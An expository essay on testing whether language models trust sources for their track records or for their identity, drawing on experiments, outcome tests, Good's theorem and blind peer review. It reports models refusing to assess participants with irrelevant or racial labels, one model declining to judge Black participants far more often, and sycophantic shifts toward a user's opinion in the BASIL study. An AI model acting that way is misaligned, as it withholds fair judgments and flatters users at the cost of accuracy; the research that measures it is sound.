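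*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design, set in an invented village where two men, Oren and Teo, forecast the river level each week. Guan gave six models a 20-week log in which one man was right 18 times and the other 10 times, and swapped the names between the records so neither name could explain the result. The models rated a new river forecast as more likely when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the worse one did. The gap ranged from 15.5 percentage points (Llama 3.3 70B) to 41.1 (Qwen3.5 27B). For a forecast that starts at even odds, a model that took both records at face value would show a gap of 40 points.

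### An invented example

Suppose the sources belong to two groups, labelled A and B. Each has answered 200 questions, either 80% or 60% of them correctly. The test gives these results:

| Source | Justified shift | Measured shift | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 80% correct | 1.39 | 1.5 | 82% |
| A, 60% correct | 0.41 | 1.1 | 75% |
| B, 80% correct | 1.39 | 0.9 | 71% |
| B, 60% correct | 0.41 | 0.5 | 62% |

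Improving a source's record from 60% to 80% should add 0.98 to the measured shift, but it adds only 0.4 under either label. The slope is therefore about 0.41, so the model underweights the records. Changing the label from B to A with the record unchanged adds 0.6, which is the identity effect. This is larger than the 0.4 added by the better record, so the model trusts an A who was right 60% of the time more than a B who was right 80% of the time.

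The line for A has an intercept of about 0.93. If the pattern continued, an A who did no better than a coin toss would still raise the model's belief from 50% to 72%. For B, the figure would be 58%.

A weak response to records makes the model less accurate but does not by itself disadvantage either group, while the identity effect does disadvantage one of them. A test of the model's average trust in sources would find little wrong and miss both faults, because the four measured shifts average 1.0 and the justified shifts average 0.90.

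### Lengthening the record

A slope below 1 can be sensible caution when the records are short. Suppose a judge starts by expecting every source to be right half the time and gives this expectation the weight of ten answers. Its slope should be about 0.43 after ten answers, 0.59 after 20 and 0.93 after 200. A slope of 0.41 would be reasonable after ten answers but hard to defend after 200.

Longer records also help explain an identity effect. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey of economic theory, describes a result by Bohren, Imas and Rosenberg. Discrimination that comes from beliefs about a group shrinks as information about the individual's performance becomes more accurate, but discrimination that comes from dislike may not.

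The shrinkage rule for the pharmacy colleges gives each group's average the weight of ten answers, so a 20-point gap between group averages should fall to about one point after 200 answers. In the example, the gap between the two 80% sources is still 11 points after 200 answers. If the gap began at 20 points, the model must be giving each group's average the weight of about 230 answers. That weight would be right only if the members of each group were almost equally reliable, with a standard deviation of about three points.

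In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) studied how identity effects changed as a record grew. In their game, one urn holds mostly red chips and another mostly blue. The model sees a chip from one urn, and a participant then reports the colour of another chip from the same urn. The model must say how likely the participant is to report truthfully, then estimate which urn the chips came from.

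This game has an exact answer. Suppose 70% of the chips in the red urn are red, 70% of the chips in the blue urn are blue, and the participant reports truthfully 80% of the time. The probability of a "red" report is then 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% if the chips come from the red urn, and 38% if they come from the blue urn. The report should therefore shift the log-odds toward the red urn by 0.49, compared with 0.85 for a red chip shown directly to the model.

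In one version, the same participant made reports for twelve rounds. After each round, the model saw the real chip and received a score for its estimate of the participant's truthfulness. Participants described as Black and as white had identical records. By the last rounds, the models' estimates for the two differed by less than two percentage points in four of the five configurations tested. Claude Opus 5 initially trusted the Black participant more, and this gap also shrank as the record grew. The gaps therefore behaved like expectations that the models revised in response to evidence.

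The models needed to see the outcomes. When Arnold and colleagues scored GPT-5.6 Luna, set to reason briefly, but never showed it the real chips, it estimated 50% in almost every first round and kept that estimate for all twelve rounds. This guaranteed a score of 0.75 per round, whereas an estimate of 80% would have averaged 0.84.

### BASIL: comparing a model with its own probabilities

Many questions have no checkable answers, so sources can't have track records on them. For such questions, *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's judgments are consistent with its own stated probabilities. The researchers asked models, for example, how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. Each model stated how likely an outcome was and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate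 the probability the model should assign to the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compared it with the probability the model actually gave.

Atwell and colleagues also varied whether the prompt included an opinion. In one version nobody expressed a view, in another a named third person predicted the outcome, and in a third the user did. The difference between the first two versions shows the effect of hearing that somebody agrees. They treat any further shift when the opinion is the user's own as sycophancy.

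This additional shift was 0.62 in log-odds for Llama 3.2 3B, enough to move a belief from 50% to 65%, but only about 0.07 for GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-4o mini responded much more to being given any opinion at all, with a shift of 0.32 for the third person.

Comparison with a third person is clearly better than counting every change of mind as sycophancy, but it still has the identification problem, because a user who describes a negotiation may have taken part in it and know more than the third person does. BASIL's measure of error has a different limitation. The ideal probability accounts for the evidence but not for anybody's opinion, so the measure treats every opinion as worthless.

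A model's trust can also be consistent without being earned. If a model assigns the same probability to a Romanian making a claim whether the claim is true or false, it is consistent for the model to ignore the claim. The error is in those initial probabilities, and only evidence from outside the model can reveal it.

Most of the models were far from consistent even before an opinion was added. Their typical error ranged from about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini to 45 for Mistral 7B. Adding an opinion sometimes reduced the error, because a model that had underweighted the evidence moved further in the right direction, but for the wrong reason.

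Atwell and colleagues then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own most consistent answers. The additional shift for users fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but the shift for third persons rose from about zero to 0.66, so the total effect of a user's opinion fell by only a third. The training largely made the model treat other people's opinions as it treated the user's.

Asking a model for the probability of the evidence can fail completely. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and Claude, and 99.0% and 95.6% of their likelihood ratios, respectively, were infinite. A ratio is infinite when the model gives the evidence zero probability under one of the two hypotheses. Bayes' rule then requires certainty in the other, so such answers can't show how well a model weighs evidence. Supplying a record avoids this problem because the experimenter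 calculates the likelihood ratio.

### Ruling out other explanations

Some models react to any description of a speaker. Arnold and colleagues described some participants as left-handed, tall or late, and models refused to assess these participants far more often than those with no description. An experimenter who compared "a Black participant" with "another participant" would therefore blame race for an effect that any label might have. A fair test would compare "a Black participant" with participants given another racial label and with participants given irrelevant labels.

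Arnold and colleagues also found that averages can conceal unequal treatment. Models often put a participant's truthfulness at exactly 50%, which makes the report worthless, but hardly ever between 50% and 60%, so an answer of 50% seemed to be a non-judgment rather than a sign of strong distrust. With more extensive reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 50% for 46% of participants described as Black and 9% of those described as white. When it gave another figure, its estimates were slightly higher for the Black participants, at 85% against 81%.

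These differences cancelled out for two male professors. The model declined to judge the Black professor 27% of the time and the white one 10%, yet its average estimate for both was 77%. A test that compared only averages, or discarded the refusals, would have missed the problem. In the test with supplied records, the experimenter should therefore count shifts of exactly zero separately.

A model's preference for a particular answer or position in the prompt can also look like trust in a source. Schuster and colleagues say that experiments on models have to control for both. Each source should give each answer equally often, and sources shown together should appear in both orders. A tendency to answer "yes", for example, then cancels out.

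One can test trust without a track record by changing the order of the information. A Bayesian judge reaches the same belief whichever piece of information comes first. Little and Nunnari showed some people a party's endorsement before the reasons for and against a proposition, and others afterwards. If party loyalty distorted how people read the reasons, the endorsement should have mattered more when it came first, but it didn't. In another experiment, people had to argue for or against a proposition. When they learned their side after reading the information, those arguing for the proposition were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for it than those arguing against it. The difference was nearly 12% when they learned their side before reading.

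An experimenter can do the same with a model by putting the speaker's identity before or after the record. If the identity has a larger effect when it comes first, it may be changing how the model reads the record. Models can also be sensitive to position for unrelated reasons, so the experimenter should repeat the comparison with meaningless labels in place of the identity.

How credible a model finds a speaker can depend on whether the claim is expected from that speaker. Guan attributed meaningless New Age statements to a physicist or a spiritual leader, then reworded them in the vocabulary of physics without adding any meaning. Models mostly found the spiritual leader more credible on the original statements. After the rewording, the leader's credibility fell in all twelve combinations of model and prompt format, by 0.4 to 4.6 points on a seven-point scale. An experiment with only one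 kind of statement would have suggested a general preference for one of the speakers. A test should therefore attribute both expected and unexpected claims to each speaker.

A good record in one field also need not count in another. Oren and Teo then explained events in the village, such as a summer fever, by either a natural cause or a spirit. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster extra credit for natural explanations but almost none for spiritual ones. This may be sensible, since forecasting a river well is little evidence of knowing about spirits. It may also be reasonable for a source's identity to affect the judgment more when the claim is outside the field of the record, because the judge then has less relevant evidence about the individual.

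Asking the model how accurate each source is helps to locate a fault. In the invented example, if the model estimates 80% for both of the better sources, it has read the records correctly, and the label must have affected how it used them. If it estimates 82% and 71%, the label has already affected its estimate. Guan's models chose to consult the better forecaster in at least 96% of trials, so Llama 3.3 70B's small gap on river forecasts doesn't come from failing to identify the better one.

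A model's numerical estimates are more useful for this test than its stated reasons. In Arnold and colleagues' game, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote that it had no independent information about a Black professor's honesty and put his truthfulness at 50%. Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had no track record for a white participant and gave 90%.

### Measuring the shifts accurately

Log-odds become unstable near certainty. Jhang notes that a model already reporting 100% can't show any effect from supporting evidence. Asking for five weighted estimates made answers at the extremes less common in all 15 configurations Jhang tested, though it also made some models' answers move less.

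Researchers often replace extreme answers with slightly less extreme ones. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs, replaced 0 and 1 with 0.01 and 0.99. A change from 50% to 100% then counts as a shift of 4.6 in log-odds, but it would have counted as 6.9 if 1 had been replaced with 0.999. If many answers are extreme, this arbitrary choice can determine the slope, so the experimenter should check that the conclusion holds with other replacement values.

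The problem also arises when researchers estimate a probability by running the same prompt many times. If the model gives an answer k times in n runs, Guo and colleagues calculate its log-odds as log((k + ½)/(n − k + ½)), which stays finite even if k is 0 or n. The highest possible value is 6.9 with 500 runs but only 3.7 with 20. A model that started at 90% could therefore show an upward shift of at most 1.5 with 20 runs, however much it trusted the source.

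Guan ran into this difficulty at the low end of the scale. Without an endorsement, the models rated the spiritual explanations only 0 to 7 out of 100, which left little room for distrust of a source to show. Guan added a version in which the model played a villager in a world where people believe in spirits. The ratings rose, and four of the five models still gave the forecaster's record less weight for spiritual explanations.

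Repeating the same question is no substitute for asking more questions. Guan's comparison of the physicist and the spiritual leader used only two statements of each kind. When the models answered without playing a person, some gave the same rating in all 301 repetitions. The repetitions measured these models' reactions to those statements very precisely, but gave little information about how they would react to other statements.

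Testing both labels on the same questions requires far fewer questions than testing each label on different ones, because much of the variation between questions is the same for every source. If the shifts under labels A and B were as closely correlated as those for dogs and friends in Gemma, using the same questions would require only about a ninth as many per label.

Memorised answers are another reason to start with questions on which the model is unsure. A model that has memorised the answer can respond without using the source, which would look like a failure to use the source's track record. Testers can avoid this with invented games, such as Arnold and colleagues' urns, or with questions about events that happened after the model's training.

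With real sources, the experimenter also has to choose whose reliability ratings to use. Random errors in the ratings flatten the slope. If half the variation in a set of ratings is error, even a judge who knew every outlet's true reliability would have a slope of only about 0.5. Systematic errors are worse. If the raters underrate conservative newspapers, a model that judges those newspapers correctly will seem to favour them. The best remedy is to check each outlet's past claims in the relevant field, but this takes much more work. An experimenter who uses existing ratings can at least repeat the analysis with ratings from organisations that disagree.

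### How to interpret the results

These interpretations assume that the model can recall the records correctly and that the controls have ruled out simpler causes.

| Result | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Slope near 1, no identity effect | The model uses these records well and treats these identities equally | Whether it does so with real sources, whose records it has to remember |
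| Slope near 0, no identity effect | The model is even-handed but ignores relevant evidence | Whether it would use the same evidence in another form |
| Positive intercept under every label | The model moves towards any answer that somebody names | Whether it is deferring to the user or reacting to the mention of an answer |
| Identity effect that shrinks at the expected rate | The model starts with an expectation about the group and gives it up as evidence grows | Whether the expectation was accurate, and whether using it was fair |
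| Identity effect that persists with long records | The model resists evidence about individuals, which is prejudice by the working definition | Whether the cause is something like dislike or an overconfident belief about the group |
| Identity effect only on surprising claims | The model reacts to a mismatch between speaker and claim | Whether such claims from such speakers are in fact less reliable |

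Even if a speaker's identity doesn't affect a model's judgment when the speaker has a long record, it may still do so when the record is short or missing, as it will be for most speakers. To call that effect unearned, the experimenter needs accurate statistics about the groups, as Bohren and colleagues had for the American and Indian workers.

### When only past decisions are available

Sometimes researchers have only a log of which claims a model accepted, not an experiment. Economists who study lending are in a similar position. They can compare how often banks lend to black and white applicants with similar incomes and credit scores, but the banks may have used other relevant information that the researchers can't see. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) describes how Gary Becker's *outcome test* tries to avoid this problem by comparing the results of the decisions.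 If black borrowers repay their loans more often than white ones, the bank may have been lending only to exceptionally good black applicants.

Knowles, Persico and Todd (2001), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, applied this idea to police in Maryland, who searched African-American motorists' cars much more often than white motorists'. If the police were only trying to maximise arrests, searches of both groups should succeed equally often. The results were consistent with no racial prejudice against African-Americans.

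The same test for a language model would compare the share of true claims among those it accepted from each group. If that share were higher for Romanians, the model would seem to have applied a stricter standard to them.

This inference can fail even if the model estimates every probability correctly. Suppose it accepts any claim that is at least 70% likely to be true, whoever makes it. The Romanians' claims are either 90% or 50% likely to be true, and the Swiss men's either 75% or 50%. The accepted claims will be true 90% of the time for the Romanians and 75% for the Swiss, even though the model applied the same standard to both. The test compares averages over all accepted claims, but a double standard affects only the claims near the cutoff. Economists call this problem *inframarginality*.

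The test can also miss prejudice. Suppose instead that the Romanians' claims are 90%, 75% or 50% likely to be true, and the Swiss men's are either 90% or 50%. If the model's threshold for accepting a claim is 70% for the Swiss and 80% for Romanians, it accepts only the 90% claims from each group. The success rates are equal, yet the model has rejected the Romanians' 75% claims, which it would have accepted from a Swiss man. The test misses this because it counts only the claims the model accepts.

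In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test could give misleading results in practice. Their alternative, the *threshold test*, estimates both the range of risk within each group and the standard that police applied to that group.

Knowles and colleagues' version of the outcome test relies on a model of how motorists respond to the police. People who expect more searches have more reason to leave their drugs at home, which can even out the success rates. Sources have no comparable reason to change what they say in response to one language model's standards, so this defence of the outcome test doesn't apply to language models. However, unlike traffic stops, a language model's judgments can be rerun. As long as the same version of the model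 is still running, an experimenter can submit each logged claim again under a different name, including the claims that the model rejected.

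## When should a model judge a claim without knowing its source?

Changing the name on a claim can reveal whether a model treats sources fairly. Someone who only wants a fair answer could instead hide the name and have the model judge *source-blind*. Real judges do better this way in several situations, although an ideal reasoner would never expect to gain by ignoring evidence such as a source's record.

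### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that an ideal reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

Suppose a model chooses claims for a medical newsletter and can't tell from the wording which ones are true. It gains 1 point for printing a true claim, loses 2 for printing a false one, and scores 0 for leaving a claim out. Half the claims come from a careful clinic, and 90% of those are true. The other half come from a careless clinic, and 30% of those are true.

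If the model can't see where the claims come from, it should give each one a 60% chance of being true. Printing a claim would score 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 points on average, so the model should print nothing. If it can see the clinics' names, it should print only the careful clinic's claims, which score 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 points each on average. Its average score over all the claims then rises from 0 to 0.35 points.

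Good's proof makes the same comparison for any decision. Write P(e) for the probability that the evidence turns out to be e, and U(a | e) for the value the reasoner expects from action a after learning e. Then:

Σ P(e) × max U(a | e) ≥ max Σ P(e) × U(a | e)

The left side is for a reasoner that looks at the evidence first and picks the best action for each possible finding, and the right side is for one that picks a single action without looking. The left side can't be smaller, because a reasoner that has looked can still take the action it would have picked without looking. The two sides are equal if the evidence could never improve the decision.

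Good's theorem holds only under certain conditions. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls its general conclusion false and examines the assumptions behind its proof. Getting the evidence must take no money, time or effort, and it must not change the facts on which the success of each action depends. The reasoner must also update by Bayes' rule and then take the action with the highest expected value. *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that the theorem doesn't extend to reasoners with imprecise beliefs, such as one who puts a source's reliability somewhere between 40% and 80% and can't narrow it down.

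### When hiding the source helps

A model that misjudges how reliable a source is from its name doesn't meet these conditions. Suppose the careless clinic is famous, and the model mistakes it for the careful one and prints its claims. The model loses 1.1 points on each of those claims and averages −0.55 points, which is worse than printing nothing. If the model instead confused the two clinics at random, hiding the names would raise its score only if it confused them on more than about 39% of the claims.

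Replacing a source's name with its track record is often better than hiding everything about the source. The description "a clinic that was right in 180 of its last 200 claims" gives the model the information it needs without a name that could prejudice it. This should suit current models, which made almost no use of what they remembered about news outlets but mostly backed the predictor with the better record when they could see both records.

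If the model can check a claim's content directly, the source adds no evidence about whether the claim is true, so hiding the source's name only removes a possible cause of error.

A visible name does more lasting harm when the judgment also affects the reputation it relies on. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described the *Matthew effect*, in which researchers who are already famous get most of the credit for new work. Suppose two researchers are equally good, but one gets a paper accepted by luck. If the next reviewers treat that acceptance as evidence of quality, they will be slightly kinder to that researcher's next paper, and if it is accepted, later reviewers will see two acceptances. These look like a track record, even though nobody has checked whether the papers' claims proved true.

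*The present and future of peer review* notes that small biases can accumulate in this way into large disparities. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its articles when reviewers could see the authors' names, even after accounting for the conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own review rules, so some other difference between them may explain the gap.

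Courts face a similar problem when one witness's evidence influences another's. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes a DNA examiner who knows that an eyewitness has identified the suspect. Suppose the identification should multiply the odds of guilt by 4 and an ambiguous DNA sample should multiply them by 2. If the examiner lets the identification influence their reading of the sample and reports that the sample multiplies the odds by 8, the court will count the identification twice and multiply the odds by 32 instead of 8.

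Sometimes fairness to the author is itself a goal. In *The requirement of total evidence*, Schurz uses Good's proof to defend the principle that people should base their beliefs on all their evidence. He also discusses the principle's apparent conflict with anti-discrimination rules, for example about a job applicant's sex. An ideal teacher could read the name on an essay and still mark it fairly, so Good's theorem gives no reason to hide the name. But the student can't see how the teacher arrived at the mark. Hiding the name assures the student that it didn't affect the mark, without relying on the teacher's self-control, which Dror thinks is a poor defence against bias.

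### Experiments on blind peer review

A notorious experiment on authors' names in peer review is hard to interpret. In 1982 the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci reported that, with the authors' permission, they had resubmitted twelve published papers to the journals that had first printed them, using invented names and made-up institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin recount in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017) that only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions, so nine papers went through a full review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for serious flaws in method.

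Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, so some of the rejections may have been bad luck. When a machine-learning conference put some papers through two parallel reviews, the results implied that repeating the selection would accept only 38–64% of the papers accepted the first time. Without any bias, journals would reject at least eight of nine good papers about 9% of the time at the lower acceptance rate and 0.2% of the time at the higher one.

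Tomkins and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment at WSDM 2017, a conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups and showed only one group the authors' names and institutions. Most of the 500 papers received two reviews from each group. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of each paper's quality, then estimated how much a name added to the odds of a positive review from reviewers who could see it.

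A famous author multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58, and a top company (Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook) by 2.10. A paper with a 30% chance of a positive review would rise to 41% with a famous author and 47% with an author from one of these companies. For papers with a female author, the multiplier was 0.78. This effect was not statistically significant, but it became significant when the researchers combined their results with those of other experiments.

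These multipliers may be too high. Two blind reviewers of the same paper agreed only weakly, with a correlation of 0.38, so their scores were a poor measure of quality. If famous authors' papers were better in ways that these two reviewers missed, the reviewers who could see names would have scored them higher even if they had ignored the names. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who could see names favoured papers from top universities and companies, so the two groups differed in how much they wanted the same papers.

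*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided both problems by using a single paper, written by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics with 54,000 citations, and his former student Sabiou Inoua, who had 42. The researchers sent it out for review by a finance journal with only Smith's name, only Inoua's name or no name. According to *Pandora's Box*, they also randomly assigned one of the three versions to people who had agreed to review the paper without seeing a name. This kept the name from influencing who took part.

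| Author shown | Agreed to review | Recommended rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 38.5% | 23% |
| No author | 30.7% | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 28.5% | 65% |

Compared with the version without a name, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points, and Inoua's raised it by 17. The odds of avoiding a recommendation to reject were about six times higher for Smith, the laureate, than for Inoua, the student. Huber and colleagues conclude that hiding authors' names is a minimum requirement for unbiased review.

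That conclusion rests on one paper, which tested an extreme difference in status. Smaller differences seem to matter less. Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, asked 4,147 scientists in six fields to rate abstracts with different countries and universities attached, and found only weak evidence of bias. In an older experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to the *American Economic Review* to blind or ordinary review. Blinding made little difference to authors at the very top and bottom institutions, but authors at middling ones did better when reviewers could see who they were.

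### When anonymity hurt minority applicants

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, evaluated a trial in which the French public employment service removed names from job applications. Hiring firms could choose whether to take part, and the researchers then randomly assigned those that did to receive either anonymous or ordinary résumés. The firms with anonymous résumés were *less* likely to interview and hire minority candidates.

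Behaghel and colleagues give two explanations. Firms chose whether to join the trial, so it may have attracted employers who already treated minority candidates well. Anonymity also prevented employers from making allowances. An employer who knows that an applicant belongs to a minority may give less weight to something unfavourable in the résumé.

Making allowances can be accurate as well as kind, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all applicants are capable, whatever their background. Among majority applicants, 10% of the capable ones and 30% of the others have a long gap in employment. Among minority applicants, who face discrimination elsewhere, the figures are 25% and 40%. A gap should lower an employer's estimate that an applicant is capable from 50% to 25% for a majority applicant, but only to 38% for a minority applicant. If a fifth of the applicants belong to the minority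 and the employer can't tell which, the estimate for everyone with a gap is 29%. For minority applicants, this is nine points lower than it would be if the employer knew their background.

Good's theorem is relevant even where fairness matters, because background information can help a judge interpret the rest of the evidence, and a judge who was using it well will do worse without it. The French trial probably included few firms that discriminate, so its result doesn't show that anonymous applications would hurt minorities at those firms.

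### Judging twice

A judge doesn't have to choose between hiding the source and using it. The following two-pass procedure does both:

1. Remove the source's name and anything else that gives it away. Ask the model how likely the claim is to be true and which parts it had to take on trust.
2. Record the answer so that nobody can change it later.
3. Reveal the source, look up its track record in this field, and check for conflicts of interest.
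4. Adjust the recorded answer by a stated amount, using a rule written before anyone saw the name.

When a claim comes without supporting evidence, the model can add the logarithm of the source's likelihood ratio to the log-odds it recorded when judging blind. Suppose it gave a 40% chance to the claim that one in 200 patients develops liver damage. Learning that the claim came from the drug regulator, with a likelihood ratio of 9, raises this to 86%, while an anonymous account with a ratio of 1.2 raises it to 44%. A Swiss man and a Romanian man with the same record receive the same adjustment, so the procedure removes the identity effect from this step.

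A model should adjust its judgment less for the source when it has already considered evidence given in the text, such as the trial results behind a toxicologist's endorsement. It should make no adjustment for a proof it has checked completely.

This procedure suits language models better than people, because a model starts each request afresh, whereas a person can't forget a name after seeing it. An ordinary program can look up the source's record and do the addition, so the model never needs to be given the name.

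The WSDM experiment offers some indirect evidence that judges stand by a blind judgment after learning the source. After the scoring, all the reviewers could see the authors' names while they discussed the papers. Those who had scored blind changed 41 scores and the others changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The blind reviewers also didn't make larger changes. But reviewers changed fewer than 4% of all the scores, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

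Forensic scientists developed a similar method. A fingerprint examiner who studies the suspect's print first may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Sequential unmasking* therefore requires the examiner to analyse and document the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's. The original version of the method allowed any number of later changes to the analysis, as long as the examiner documented them.

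Dror, Thompson and colleagues argue in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) that documentation only makes bias easier to notice. Their version, *linear sequential unmasking*, also limits the changes examiners can make. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or allow examiners to add features but not delete any. Alternatively, examiners could state their confidence in each judgment at the start. They could then revise tentative judgments fairly freely, but changing a confident one would require a blind review by a colleague or be forbidden. Dror and colleagues mention an FBI study in which an examiner made substantial revisions after seeing the comparison print and reached a mistaken identification.

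Both methods make the judge commit to an answer before seeing relevant but potentially biasing information. Unmasking then restricts which revisions an examiner may make, while the two-pass procedure fixes the size of the revision. This is possible because a source's track record can be expressed as a number, whereas examiners have no formula for how much a suspect's print should change their reading of a smudge. The forensic rule about confidence is still worth borrowing. If the source's record would overturn an answer the model gave with great confidence, a second blind judge should look at the claim before anyone applies the adjustment.

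Some information should stay hidden in both passes. Fingerprint examiners learn about the suspect's criminal history in over 40% of requests, according to Dror, although it has no bearing on whether two prints match. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded form of unmasking that first removes such irrelevant information, then orders the rest, starting with the most objective, most relevant and least biasing.

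### What hiding a name can't do

Authors are often recognisable from their text. Tomkins and colleagues cite work by Hill and Provost in which a program identified who wrote 40–50% of anonymous papers, and about 80% when the author had published at least 100 others. The problem is worse with language models because they were trained on many of the texts that people ask them to judge, such as the *PNAS* papers whose authors GPT-4o mini could name. Topic, dialect and references to earlier work can all reveal an author. A simple precaution is to ask a separate model to guess the source. If it guesses right much more often than chance, the texts aren't really anonymous.

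Hiding only some of the names can also introduce a new bias. Models favor information with a source over information marked as having none, so when a model compares several claims, the prompt should include all of the names or none.

Source names also help a judge notice copying. Without them, five reports from one press agency look like five independent reports. Replacing each name with a neutral label such as "Source A" still shows which reports share a source, as long as known copies carry the same label as the original.

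Conflicts of interest are harder to deal with, because a blind judge can't tell that praise for a drug came from its manufacturer. The American Economic Association announced in 2011 that it would stop hiding authors' names from reviewers, partly because hiding them made such conflicts harder to spot and partly because anonymity was hard to maintain. Reviewers may also fail to notice their own conflicts. At WSDM, 59 of the 121 reviewers who could see names had a recorded conflict with at least one paper, compared with 47 of the 121 who couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and the conference software detected some conflicts automatically.

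Forgery is another danger, because someone can invent a convincing report of a trial, and a model that sees only the text cannot discover that the hospital never ran it. Dror's remedy for bias in criminal investigations, *compartmentalisation*, would help here. People who do different jobs on a case work separately, and each receives only the information needed for that job. A separate person or program could check who wrote the text, whether it is genuine and who paid for it, while the model judges the content without seeing the source's name.

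### Six cases

A model should judge a proof without knowing who wrote it. Each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't, and knowing that the author is famous can only lead the model to skip checking a step. If the proof is too long or too difficult to check, the model may rely on the author's record, but it should say so rather than claim to have verified the proof.

A model should also grade an essay without knowing who wrote it, and the mark should not change once the name is revealed, because a student's earlier results are no reason to change it. Checking for plagiarism may require comparing the essay with the student's other work, but someone else can do that without telling the model the student's name.

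For a **job application**, the employer should remove the name, photograph, sex and nationality but keep qualifications and experience, which are evidence about the individual. If applicants submit a sample of their work, the model should score it before seeing anything else. The French trial is a good reason not to assume that anonymity helps minorities. An employer can test its effect by running the same applications through the model with and without the personal details and comparing which candidates it selects. Letting applicants explain gaps in their own words would restore some of the background that anonymity removes.

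Whoever judges an **eyewitness report** needs to know where the witness stood, how good the light was, whether the witness had been drinking, and whether they had a reason to lie, so the source shouldn't be hidden completely. The witness's race and looks should stay hidden, which is why Dror suggests assessing credibility from a written transcript instead of a video. A model that reads transcripts is already partly protected, though names and dialect may still reveal the witness's background. The model should assess whether the account is consistent before it learns about the conditions and motives.

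If a medical claim, such as a figure for liver damage, comes without supporting data, a model that doesn't know the source has almost no basis for judging it. The model should therefore be told the source's field, record, access to trial data and financial interests, but not the source's nationality, unless that affects access to the facts.

The best case for judging a claim twice, first without its source and then with it, is a study whose data outsiders can't inspect. The model can assess the design and statistics blind, but the value of the results depends on facts about the researchers. Suppose a drug has a 30% chance of working, and a trial looks favourable 80% of the time if the drug works and 5% of the time if it doesn't. One favourable trial should then raise the probability that the drug works to 87%. But if the company ran twenty trials and published only the best, it would have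 a favourable one to publish 64% of the time if the drug were useless, and almost always if it worked. The probability should then rise only to 40%. The published paper could be identical in both cases, so the model can't choose between 87% and 40% without knowing how the company decides which trials to publish.

### What developers and researchers advise

In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks the model to weigh its sources. The constitution is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match it.

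OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganised around five underlying values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a model that accepts a figure only because a regulator published it should tell the user so. Another value, care, includes following relevant professional norms. Where anonymous marking is the norm, this could be a reason for the model to ignore a student's name when marking.

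The new version also has a subsection called "consider context carefully", but it covers how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to understand what people want. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes OpenAI's chain of command, which settles whose instructions a model should follow when they conflict, not whose claims it should believe. A user may be entitled to instruct the model and still be wrong about a drug's side effects.

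*AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a summary of Germani and Spitale's experiment by their university, UZH, recommends asking a model the same question twice, once with the source and once without. This easily shows whether the name matters, but the user still has to decide which answer to believe. The answer without the name is better for the statement on Taiwan, which gives its own reasons, but the answer with the name may be better for a bare medical figure. The summary also suggests checking the result with a second model. This is a less reliable test for prejudice, since all four models in the experiment agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China.

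In the experiments with news articles and shopping agents, telling a model to ignore a name it could see was a weak substitute for removing the name. The decision to hide a source therefore falls mainly to the application's developer, who controls what the model receives and in what order.
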